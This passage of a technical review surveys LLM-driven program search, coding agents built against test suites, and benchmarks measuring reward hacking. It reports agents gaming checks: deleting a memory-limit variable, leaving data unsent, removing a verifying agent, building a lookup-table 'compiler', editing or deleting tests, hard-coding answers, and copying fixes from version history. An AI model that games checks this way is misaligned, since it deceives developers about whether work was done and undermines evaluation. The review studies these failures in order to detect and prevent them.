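| Scheduling database transactions | Higher | 2,725 | 4,239 | 3,616 |
| Renting spare machines in one region | Lower | 101.7 | 95.7 | 112.7 |
| Renting spare machines in several regions | Lower | 92.3 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| Improving a team of AI agents | Higher | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0.188 |
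| Controlling network congestion | Higher | 69.0 | 115.2 | 69.0 |

On six tasks, every combination at least matched the human baseline on average. On Cloudcast, the searches learned to send data through a shared tree of connections, which cost 31% less than sending a separate copy to each destination, but the best average cost was still 10% above that of the published human design. On the team-of-agents task, no average reached the baseline either, although the paper's summary lists a 7% improvement.

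The largest gains have caveats. The paper's best-known result is a program that balances experts 13 times faster than a company's private version. It came from ShinkaEvolve, whose average scores on that task, 0.118 and 0.120, were below the baseline. The gain in transaction scheduling applies to a variant of the problem with no published solution. On the original problem, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the known method, probably because the model had seen it in training. Some figures are also inconsistent within the paper. For example, the saving from renting machines in several regions is 26% in one place and 17% in another.

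### What the evaluators missed

Several searches raised the score without doing the task. In one, the task was to spread the experts in a mixture-of-experts model across GPUs so that no GPU had too much work. Experts are the model's many sub-networks, and the model sends each piece of text to only a few of them. One program got a high balance score by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. Cheng and colleagues changed the evaluator to require at least one copy of every expert.

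In Prism, the model was allowed to rewrite the whole file, and it deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. In Cloudcast, the model should have changed only the function that finds a path for the data. Instead, it rewrote the whole program and left some partitions of the data unsent, so it falsely appeared to save 90%.

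For both problems, Cheng and colleagues recommend restricting the model to edits inside a marked block of code. The memory limit and the code that sends the data can then stay outside the block, where the search cannot change them. They compare a limit on the number of changed lines to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, since both keep the result close to its starting point. If the search needs more variety, they would allow full rewrites later, after removing any code the search does not need. They report that full rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and harder to spot, but they give only examples, not rates.

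The search on the team of agents exploited a different gap. The evaluator lowered the score for each failure it found, including failures of verification, so when the search could change the team's membership, it removed the agent that did the verification. Two searches with narrower permissions had raised the team's success at building programs from 40% to 47% and 53%, but this one lowered it to 30%. Cheng and colleagues again recommend carefully limiting what the search may change. They also recommend evaluators that combine several signals, such as correctness and robustness, and include adversarial tests.

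Restricting edits protects the code around the candidate, but it cannot correct an incomplete score. The load balancer could ignore most experts without touching any other code. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar scoring flaw in a transaction-scheduling task from the Berkeley group's benchmark. The evaluator rejected repeated transactions but never checked for missing ones. One program scheduled only one transaction from each of three workloads of 100 and scored 21,277, while complete schedules reached about 4,400.

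The same IBM researchers re-ran winning programs to look for such exploits (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*). They found that in the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. They also found Cloudcast programs that misreported their own prices, which the simulator accepted. On two geometry tasks, where the evaluators validated the output themselves, the researchers found no exploits among 120 winners on each task. A second agent could inspect winners too, but checking the output directly during the search also stops programs that use exploits from becoming parents of new programs.

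### Choosing workloads and feedback

An evaluator can score every test case correctly and still mislead the search if the cases are too similar. In one Berkeley task, a program has to finish each job by a deadline while renting cheap, spare cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. Cheng and colleagues say that a search using only one pattern of availability produced policies that did worse on unseen workloads, and that using varied patterns reduced the problem.

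The experiment cited for this claim supports it only weakly. It compares a search that used 3% of the training data with one that used all of it. The savings curves have similar shapes, and the ranking of the methods looks the same. Testing on varied workloads is still sensible, because a search cannot optimise for conditions that never affect its score. The paper also recommends a separate validation set and a penalty for long programs, to discourage hard-coded answers.

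On the same task, they varied how much the evaluator reported to the model:

- With only the overall cost, the search reduced costs by 7.7%.
- With the five worst scenarios, it reduced them by 13.0%.
- With a detailed breakdown of every case, it reduced them by 10.2%.

They attribute the weaker result from detailed feedback to overfitting. This is only one task, so the gap between 13.0% and 10.2% may partly reflect chance. The benefit of showing the worst scenarios fits with Jiang and colleagues' finding that bare scores don't show what to improve, since a list of bad cases gives the model something specific to fix.

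### How much credit does the search deserve?

The Berkeley study compares the frameworks with human designs and with one another, so it can't show how much of a gain comes from evolution and how much from a capable model making many attempts. A simple control is independent sampling, which means having the model write many programs from scratch and keeping the best.

Gideoni and colleagues ran this control on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A slightly more elaborate method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, matched or beat it on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

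Search methods that generate the same number of programs can use very different numbers of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In 600 logged runs, Oved and colleagues found that an evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes earlier programs, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal token use, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method, except that sampling was slightly ahead in one of those 12. Evolution led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem, a geometry task about spreading points inside a triangle.

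Removing exploits changed the results more than comparing methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of proposals. On transaction scheduling, one evolutionary method appeared to be five times better than sampling, but its advantage fell to 2% after the audit. Across all 15 combinations, the average advantage after the audit was 9% at equal numbers of proposals and 7% at equal tokens.

These margins also depend on the model. The main experiments used GPT-5 mini, and a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two geometry tasks gave similar results. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, evolution's average advantage was 30%. Evolution's scores were still rising when the comparison stopped, while sampling's had mostly levelled off, so a larger budget might favour evolution.

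Rankings of evolutionary methods can be unreliable because papers usually report only one to three runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, the method that ranked last on Cloudcast with one run ranked first when the researchers kept the best of 40 runs.

Results depend partly on how people define the problem. On one mathematical inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the methods Gideoni and colleagues tested lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method they tried reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt also matter. ShinkaEvolve found a known circle-packing result in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without. In the Berkeley study, progress on Cloudcast had stalled until the researchers suggested a shared tree of connections, which led to a program that improved the score by 48%.

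A fair test of evolutionary search against sampling would give both methods the same problem definition, hints and token budget, and check both sets of winning programs for exploits. Oved and colleagues had to re-run many programs for this check. They point out that it would have been enough for the evaluator to record one number per program, showing how much of the task it completed.

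## When can a test suite serve as the specification?

The program searches described above depended on evaluators that people wrote for each task. Some software already has a suitable evaluator in the thousands of tests its developers have built up over many years. A developer can give those tests to coding agents as the *specification*, the description of what a program must do, and let the agents work until the tests pass. The tests don't constrain any behaviour they don't check, so the agents can implement it however they choose.

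### A C compiler written against tests

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. They produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture" tests for GCC, the standard open-source C compiler. Carlini reports that it can also build the Linux 6.9 kernel, several databases and the game Doom.

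Each agent picked its own problem, usually the next obvious one, and claimed it by adding a file to a shared folder. No coordinating agent assigned the work. The agents used failing tests as their to-do list, so Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and their feedback. He warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem.

Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests for the kinds of mistakes he noticed Claude making. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent worked on compiling a different small project, such as SQLite or Redis. Late in the experiment, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added an automatic check that blocked commits that broke existing code. Agents also tended to spend hours running tests, so he gave them a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10%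 of the suite. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples and together covered every file.

### Differential testing

A test normally needs an expected answer worked out in advance. *Differential testing* avoids this by giving the same input to two programs that should behave alike and looking for differences. Carlini used a version of this when the agents reached the Linux kernel.

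Compiling the kernel is one large task, unlike a suite of hundreds of independent tests. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled a randomly chosen majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and see whether the failure went away.

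If the new compiler miscompiles one file out of 2,800, an agent that halves the set of suspect files with each build will find it in at most 12 builds. Since the agents tested different random sets of files, they could also work on different bugs at the same time. Some pairs of files failed together although each worked alone, and finding those pairs took a further search.

Differential testing cannot detect a mistake that both programs share. It can also cause false rejects, because the C standard leaves the behaviour of some faulty programs undefined, so two correct compilers may handle them differently.

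### What the compiler's tests left open

Carlini says that the new compiler's output is less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisation switched off. Outside benchmarks differ on the size of the gap. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) compiled SQLite with both compilers. The new compiler's version gave correct results but ran a benchmark 737 times slower than GCC's unoptimised version, taking 2 hours and 6 minutes instead of 10.3 seconds. A single query accounted for about 98% of that time, and without it the slowdown would have been about 10 to 15 times. The post attributes the slowdown to poor use of the processor's registers and cache, but estimates that these explain a slowdown of about 12 times. That query ran 158,000 times slower, so something else probably contributed. Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, used a different test program and found that the new compiler's version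 ran 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised one, though 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimised one.

The agents also relied on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors. That code must fit in 32 KB. The new compiler's version took up more than 60 KB, so the compiler calls GCC for this stage, which Carlini describes as cheating. He had asked for a compiler with no dependencies, but a kernel that GCC partly compiled can still pass a test of whether Linux boots. The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration. *CCC vs GCC* reports that the new compiler handled all 2,844 C files in a Linux kernel without an error, but the linker could not combine them.

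A C compiler should also reject invalid programs. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* gave both compilers six invalid programs, of which GCC flagged all six and Claude's compiler flagged two. For example, Claude's compiler silently accepted a call that passed three values to a function that takes two. Tests that contain only valid programs give an agent no reason to add such checks.

The new compiler also miscompiled valid programs from outside the suites. John Regehr's research group built Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs for testing compilers. Csmith relies on differential testing, while YARPGen predicts the correct output itself. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs found with Csmith's help. According to Regehr (2026), someone ran both tools on the new compiler, and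 it silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. These failure rates are not directly comparable with the 1% on the compiler suites, because the random programs can be large and one program may exercise many features.

Regehr reduced each failing YARPGen program to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 tests overnight with each tool, and neither found another miscompilation. In a later essay, he gives the number of bugs as 34. One of Codex's fixes went badly wrong because the failing program had undefined behaviour, so there was no bug to fix.

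Lattner (2026), who built the production compiler Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. He saw design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests and concluded that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite. Regehr had thought this possible, but 11 fixes were enough for the compiler to handle the part of C that his tools generate. He expects more bugs outside that part.

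A night of random testing that finds no bugs is fairly weak evidence that a compiler is correct. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that a random program generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it away from parts of the compiler. After the generator Csmith had stopped finding bugs in the compilers GCC and LLVM, other techniques found many more. Researchers also dispute how much such bugs matter to users. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) report that talks on random compiler testing often prompt this question, while some researchers regard any miscompilation as a ticking bomb.

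The tests did not require any particular design, but Lattner found a competent textbook design, with separate stages and concepts familiar from LLVM. He attributes this to training data that included LLVM and GCC. Where tests leave a choice open, the model's training may still lead it to a reasonable answer. This worked less well for the details of the code, which Carlini considers far below what an expert would write.

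### JustHTML

An HTML parser turns the text of a web page into a tree of elements. The HTML standard defines the correct tree even for broken pages, and an existing suite, html5lib-tests, contains thousands of examples. In *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, Stenström (2025) describes using agents to write a Python parser against this suite over a couple of months of his spare time. The pass rate rose from below 1% to 100%. None of the other parsers he tried reached 90%, and html5lib, the reference implementation, passed 88%.

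The finished parser was three times slower than html5lib. Stenström discarded it and had the agents start again, this time following the logic of html5ever, a fast parser written in Rust. They reached 100% a second time, but the new parser was still slower than html5lib. It became faster only after he gave the agents a tool that measures where a program spends its time and a benchmark of 100,000 popular web pages. He also chose the parser's structure himself, with a separate handler for each HTML tag, and reviewed the code as it went in.

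Stenström then used the test suite to decide which code to delete. He reasoned that the suite covered everything important, so any code that no test executed was unnecessary. The agent deleted such code and cut one component from 786 lines to 453, which also made the parser faster. He worried that he had removed too much, so he asked for a *fuzzer*, a program that generates random and often malformed input. The fuzzer crashed the parser, though he doesn't say whether the deletions caused the crash. After further fixes, the parser handled 3 million generated pages without crashing.

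Other people built parsers against the same suite. In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, Willison (2025) reports finishing a JavaScript version in 4.5 hours. In a benchmark he links to, the JavaScript version took 1,035 milliseconds, a Swift version 1,313, the Python original 4,189 and html5ever 303. The languages account for some of these differences, but the suite did not limit them.

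### Moving Bun to Rust

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, included about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move this code to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 agents at a time rewrote the code in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner has an interest in the project looking successful, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model.

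Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a language Bun runs, so they worked on both the original and the rewritten version. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in the rewrite. On one platform, the suite made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

The tests were only part of the specification. The agents translated the Zig code file by file, following a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones, and two other agents reviewed each change. Translating this way kept the structure close to the original, so Bun's team could still maintain it. When Sumner asked the agents to make everything compile, they took shortcuts, replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and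 the shortcuts stopped within hours.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, the code inside an assertion (a check that some condition holds) always runs, but the Rust equivalent that the agents used removes that code from release builds. Bun did necessary work inside one such assertion, so a feature that updates web pages during development worked in debug builds but broke in some released ones. Another mistake cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

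Bun's tests had also missed the memory bugs that prompted the port, although the suite included many checks for memory leaks. Rust's compiler adds a check that the suite could not provide, but about 4% of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust relaxes some of its rules.

| Project | What the tests fixed | What the tests left free |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Results of valid test programs; whether chosen projects compile | Speed of the compiled code; rejection of invalid programs; quality of the compiler's own code |
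| JustHTML | The tree of elements for thousands of sample documents | Speed; crashes on other input; structure |
| Bun in Rust | Behaviour on six platforms, including some limits on memory leaks | Some faults in release builds; some very large inputs; structure, which the guide and reviewers controlled |

### Opposing checks

In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) proposes adding automatic checks until an agent has no freedom to do any part of the job badly, though he considers this an aspiration. A useless solution can often pass a single check, so he recommends using checks that oppose each other.

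His main example comes from compilers, which try to work out some of a number's bits before the program runs. A *transfer function* takes the known bits of an operation's inputs and returns the known bits of its result. Suppose x is ?0?1 and y is 0?11, where each question mark is an unknown bit. A bitwise AND gives a 1 only where both inputs have a 1, so the best possible answer is 00?1.

A transfer function is *sound* if it never marks a bit as known when that bit could have the other value. It is *precise* if it leaves few bits unknown. A function that always returns ???? is sound but useless. One that returns 0001 in this case leaves no bits unknown, but it is wrong if x and y are both 0011. An agent could satisfy either check alone with a bad function, but it would need a good one to do well on both.

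Regehr gave Codex tools to verify soundness and measure precision. He says the results were better than anything he had seen in a real compiler or in his group's earlier work, but he gives no figures. Nothing limited code size, and some of the functions were quite large. He notes that a cap would be easy to add.

Regehr argues that the C compiler would have avoided its miscompilations if the agents had tested it with Csmith and YARPGen as they worked. He also speculates that the compiled code would have run faster if the agents had counted the instructions it executed, using GCC's unoptimised output as a baseline. Carlini had already made one agent responsible for efficient output, though he doesn't mention a speed score. He also tried hard to fix several of the compiler's weaknesses, without full success, so the slow code may reflect the model's limits as well as the lack of a speed measure.

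Some qualities have no good automatic check. Regehr lists software architecture, needless complexity and the polish of a user interface, and adds that fuzzers miss some security faults. An agent once gave him an elaborate system for coordinating parallel work, though the software does only one thing at a time. The agent had also written the code he asked for, so a test of that code's behaviour should still have passed.

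### Formal specifications

The strictest approach is to write the specification in mathematical form and prove that the program meets it. If the proof is valid, the program behaves as specified for every input that the specification covers, including those nobody thought to test. Csmith's developers spent about six CPU-years trying to break CompCert, a C compiler built with such proofs, and wrote of its "apparent unbreakability" (quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, 2019).

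A program can be proved to satisfy a rule and still be wrong if the rule omits a requirement. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends property-based testing, which checks a general rule on thousands of random inputs. Its example for a sorting function requires each number in the output to be no larger than the next one. A function that always returns an empty list would pass the test and could be proved to satisfy the rule, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Even the full definition of sorting, which also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, doesn't limit running time or memory use.

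*The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. A proof also applies only to the verified part of a system. For example, a verified encryption routine may still depend on a database, a file parser and outside libraries that nobody has verified. Several projects have used the proof system Lean on tens of thousands of lines of code, but this took a lot of manual work.

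### When tests are enough

A test suite works best as a specification when it is mature. Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that anyone repeating the Bun port would need tests robust enough that a pass means the program works. Few new products can meet this condition because, as Lattner observes, no test suite exists for an idea nobody has had yet.

A reference implementation helps when the test suite doesn't cover some behaviour. Carlini's agents had GCC, Stenström's had html5ever on the second attempt, and Sumner's had the entire original program. However, agents may copy the reference's mistakes. Bun's Zig code accessed a list one position past its end. The Rust version inherited this error, and the lower limit on file names made it much easier to trigger.

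Finally, the program's behaviour has to matter more than its structure. This is easiest to accept for code that people will use without changing. Regehr, who fixed the C compiler's bugs through Codex, says he doesn't want to understand its code. For software that people have to maintain, passing tests is a weaker guide to whether they will accept the code. Poor structure may also hamper agents. By the end of Carlini's experiment, new features and bug fixes frequently broke working parts of the compiler, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

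## How often do agents pass the tests but miss the specification?

Programs were passing tests without doing the task before coding agents existed. GenProg, an early system for automated program repair, evolved changes to a program until its tests passed. On a sorting task, it produced a program that returned an empty list, because the test checked only whether the output was in order. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) calls this perhaps the first recorded case of reward hacking in programming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites an older case from 1998, in which an evolutionary search for a way to land aircraft got a perfect score by applying a force so large that it overflowed to zero in the simulator.

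Estimates for recent agents range from 0% to more than 70%. Much of that range arises because some studies count every shortfall on held-out tests, while others count only deliberate cheating. Some studies set tasks that no honest program could pass.

### Thirty programs built from scratch

SpecBench has 30 tasks in C, Python and Go. The smallest is a JSON parser, whose reference solution is about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. On average, a task has 59 visible tests, which check one feature at a time, and 93 held-out tests, which mostly combine features. The reference solutions pass all of these tests. For each program an agent writes, Zhao and colleagues report the gap, which is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

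The three coding agents tested were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies.

The lookup-table "compiler" mentioned earlier is the most extreme example. Codex filled the table by running the visible test programs through GCC and recording what they printed. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method, AIDE, chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

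A more typical failure came from the SQL database task. Agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each piece passed its own tests. The pieces did not share a record of which columns existed, so queries failed when they joined two tables and then grouped by a column from the second. One such database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

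Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the main text the figure is 27 points, and it is the growth in the 90th percentile of the gap, so it describes the worst runs and not the typical one. The average gap also grew with size, but they give no slope for it. The fit has an R² of 0.21, which they call modest, and "code size" means the length of the reference solution, not of the agent's program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

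All four SpecBench authors work at Weco AI, and three of them also co-wrote the paper that introduced AIDE. The results don't obviously favour AIDE. It had the best held-out score of the three search methods with Codex, but it had the largest gap with OpenCode and selected the lookup table. SpecBench's record-keeping is a little loose. Its full task list has 31 entries instead of 30, and the run counts for the three agents add up to 1,912, not the stated total of 2,046.

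### Does a gap mean gaming?

Tests that combine features are harder even for an honest agent to pass, so a gap between visible and held-out results doesn't necessarily show reward hacking, although Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as such. Suppose each feature of a database works in 90% of the situations where a query might use it, and the database passes all the visible tests because the agent has fixed every case they check. If failures are independent, a held-out query that depends on four features works with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The gap is then 34 points without any shortcut, and with eight features it would be 57 points. Honest but imperfect work would therefore also produce a gap that grows with program size.

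The comparison between models also fits this reading. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had larger gaps, but they may simply have built worse programs rather than cut more corners. When Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample by hand, they found that deliberate exploits were rare, while isolated features and missed edge cases were much more common. They say the agent in the SQL example was not deliberately reward hacking. SpecBench probably measures mostly failures to build the whole system, which developers don't see because the visible tests pass.

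The gap can also make a bad program look better than it is. A compiler that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero, while the genuine compiler in the example above had a gap of 10 points. A developer choosing between programs should look at the held-out score first.

Zhao and colleagues also ran SpecBench's compiler tests on Claude's C compiler, which Carlini's agents wrote. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for programs from AIDE searches on the same task was 55 points. Almost all the compiler's failures came from its known weakness of accepting invalid programs. It passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs.

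The size of that gap depends heavily on which tests are in the held-out set. Of the 299 tests, 150 came from GCC's torture suite, which the compiler's developers had used and which it already passed in full, so they were not really held out. The compiler passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. Counting only those tests would make the gap more than twice as large.

An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix to the SpecBench paper, has a similar ambiguity. Agents optimised 43 GPU kernels (small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI models), using each kernel's own speed as the visible score. The researchers then measured how fast full models trained with those kernels. The study also included ten algorithm problems, where the visible score covered only some of the test cases. The visible score improved but the real one did not in 73.8% of optimisations on the kernels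 and 46.8% on the algorithm problems. On the kernels, this outcome became more common during the search, rising from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

Some of the kernel results may be exploits, but others could be real improvements that were too small to matter. If a kernel takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves only half a percent, and ordinary variation between runs could hide that. The developer still gets nothing useful, but the remedy is to optimise a different kernel rather than to detect exploits.

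### Contest problems with the answers in reach

EvilGenie tries to separate cheating from honest mistakes. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and gave the agents a folder with the problem, a file for the solution, the visible tests and the script that runs them. The agents had ten minutes and could edit any file. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. If the held-out tests, a model judge or a check for edited test files flagged a solution, a person reviewed it.

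Nine of the problems were unfair. For example, a problem might allow several correct answers while its tests accept only one. The table shows the results for the other 145.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Answers to tests written into the program | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
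| Test files changed | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Rule of thumb that doesn't solve the general problem | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Test file deleted | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Clear cheating was rare. Claude Code's figure depends on whether one counts its rules of thumb, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, and accept that it might be the best an agent can do when it cannot find a full solution. Gemini deleted the test script only after its programs had passed, perhaps because it habitually cleans up temporary files.

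On the nine unfair problems, Codex wrote the expected answers into its program four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the contrast with the other 145 is large. A faulty test can push an agent towards hard-coding answers, which testing is meant to prevent.

A gap between visible and held-out scores can come from ordinary mistakes as well as reward hacking. On the 145 fair problems, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. The researchers classified four as honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case, three as using rules of thumb, and two as reward hacks. The proportions may be different on SpecBench, where the tasks are much larger than these contest problems.

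In a second experiment, Gabor and colleagues ran more models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common set-up. They found no clear overall trend in the cheating rate over time, though it fell among Anthropic's successive reasoning models. They warn that cheating may have moved to harder tasks instead of declining, because the problems stayed the same while the models improved.

### Tests that contradict the specification

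Zhong and colleagues ruled out honest mistakes by writing tests that contradict the specification. Suppose a specification implies that f(2) is 4. In the "one-off" version of a task, they changed one test to expect 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the test that expects 4 and added another that expects 5. They told agents to follow the specification where the tests contradicted it and not to edit the tests, so any agent that passes every test has broken the instructions.

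Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. The researchers used 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects, with both versions of each task. They dropped any SWE-bench task where either the original fix or an empty change passed the altered tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, passed 49%. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Agents cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the cheating.

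Those figures are for agents given the strictest of several sets of instructions. The loosest set told agents to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the test files alone. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. In another experiment, agents could also end the task and ask for human help.

| Model and conflicting tasks | Looser instructions | Strictest instructions | Strictest, with a way to ask for help |
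|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% | not reported |
| o3, contest problems | over 85% | 33% | not reported |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3, SWE-bench | not reported | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% | much smaller effect |

Instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on contest problems but reduced it by only 12 points on SWE-bench. Giving the OpenAI models the option to ask for help reduced cheating on SWE-bench much more, probably because agents without that option had to keep working and received a new report of failed tests after each attempt. Allowing several attempts raised the average pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

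Anthropic has run a similar test. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, or 37.5% when discouraged. As with ImpossibleBench, the instruction reduced cheating much more in some models than in others.

These rates measure what agents do when they cannot pass the tests honestly, not how often they cheat in ordinary work, where most tests are sound and an honest solution exists. Gabor and colleagues also object that much of the "cheating" in ImpossibleBench consists of correcting a wrong test, which breaks the instructions but may be what a developer would want. That objection applies to some of the edits to tests, but it is harder to apply to a program that returns a wrong answer to pass a faulty test.

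The two benchmarks also report different rates for the same models. With comparable tools, ImpossibleBench found about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on altered contest problems, while EvilGenie found 44% and 33% on its nine unfair problems. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model may be more likely to write in an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is false. The difference in instructions may matter as much, because EvilGenie did not tell agents to stop when a test looked wrong.

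### Newer models, and a different kind of violation

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models released later in 2026. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations for AI, and examined 3,810 successful attempts from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent did not really solve the intended task. They call it a violation only if the record shows how the agent got around the task, that it chose to do so, and that this affected its grade or was meant to.

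In one unearned pass, an agent wrote all seven required tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one specified in the grading rubric. The evaluator should have failed the work, but the agent had not cheated.

The figures below are for SWE-Bench Pro. For each comparison, Luo and colleagues used only tasks that all the models shown had passed. They counted a task as having a violation if any successful attempt at it did.

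| Model | Tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The steep rise and fall may not reflect the models alone. Most of the violations involved finding the project's own fix in its version history, and the evaluations did not all give agents the same access to that history or to the internet. Luo and colleagues therefore do not attribute the drop to better-behaved models. The choice of tasks also contributes, because a model that stops copying a fix may fail the task, which removes that task from the count. This explains only a small part of the drop, since Fable 5's rate was 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

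Rates were lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents carry out tasks through a command line. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 12.8% of 78 tasks and GPT-6 Astra had none on 68. The Claude models listed all had rates between 1.5% and 4.5%.

An agent that copies a project's own fix has probably produced code that meets the specification, so these figures are a poor measure of how often agents deliver wrong programs. Agents can also have a low violation rate and a large SpecBench gap, because an agent can follow every rule and still build a database whose features don't work together.

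### Hiding the tests

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from agents nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance. This reduced cheating most for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited the tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways. Luo and colleagues cite a related result from METR, which found that o3 reward hacked in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. The difference may be due to agents being able to see the scoring function in the first set.

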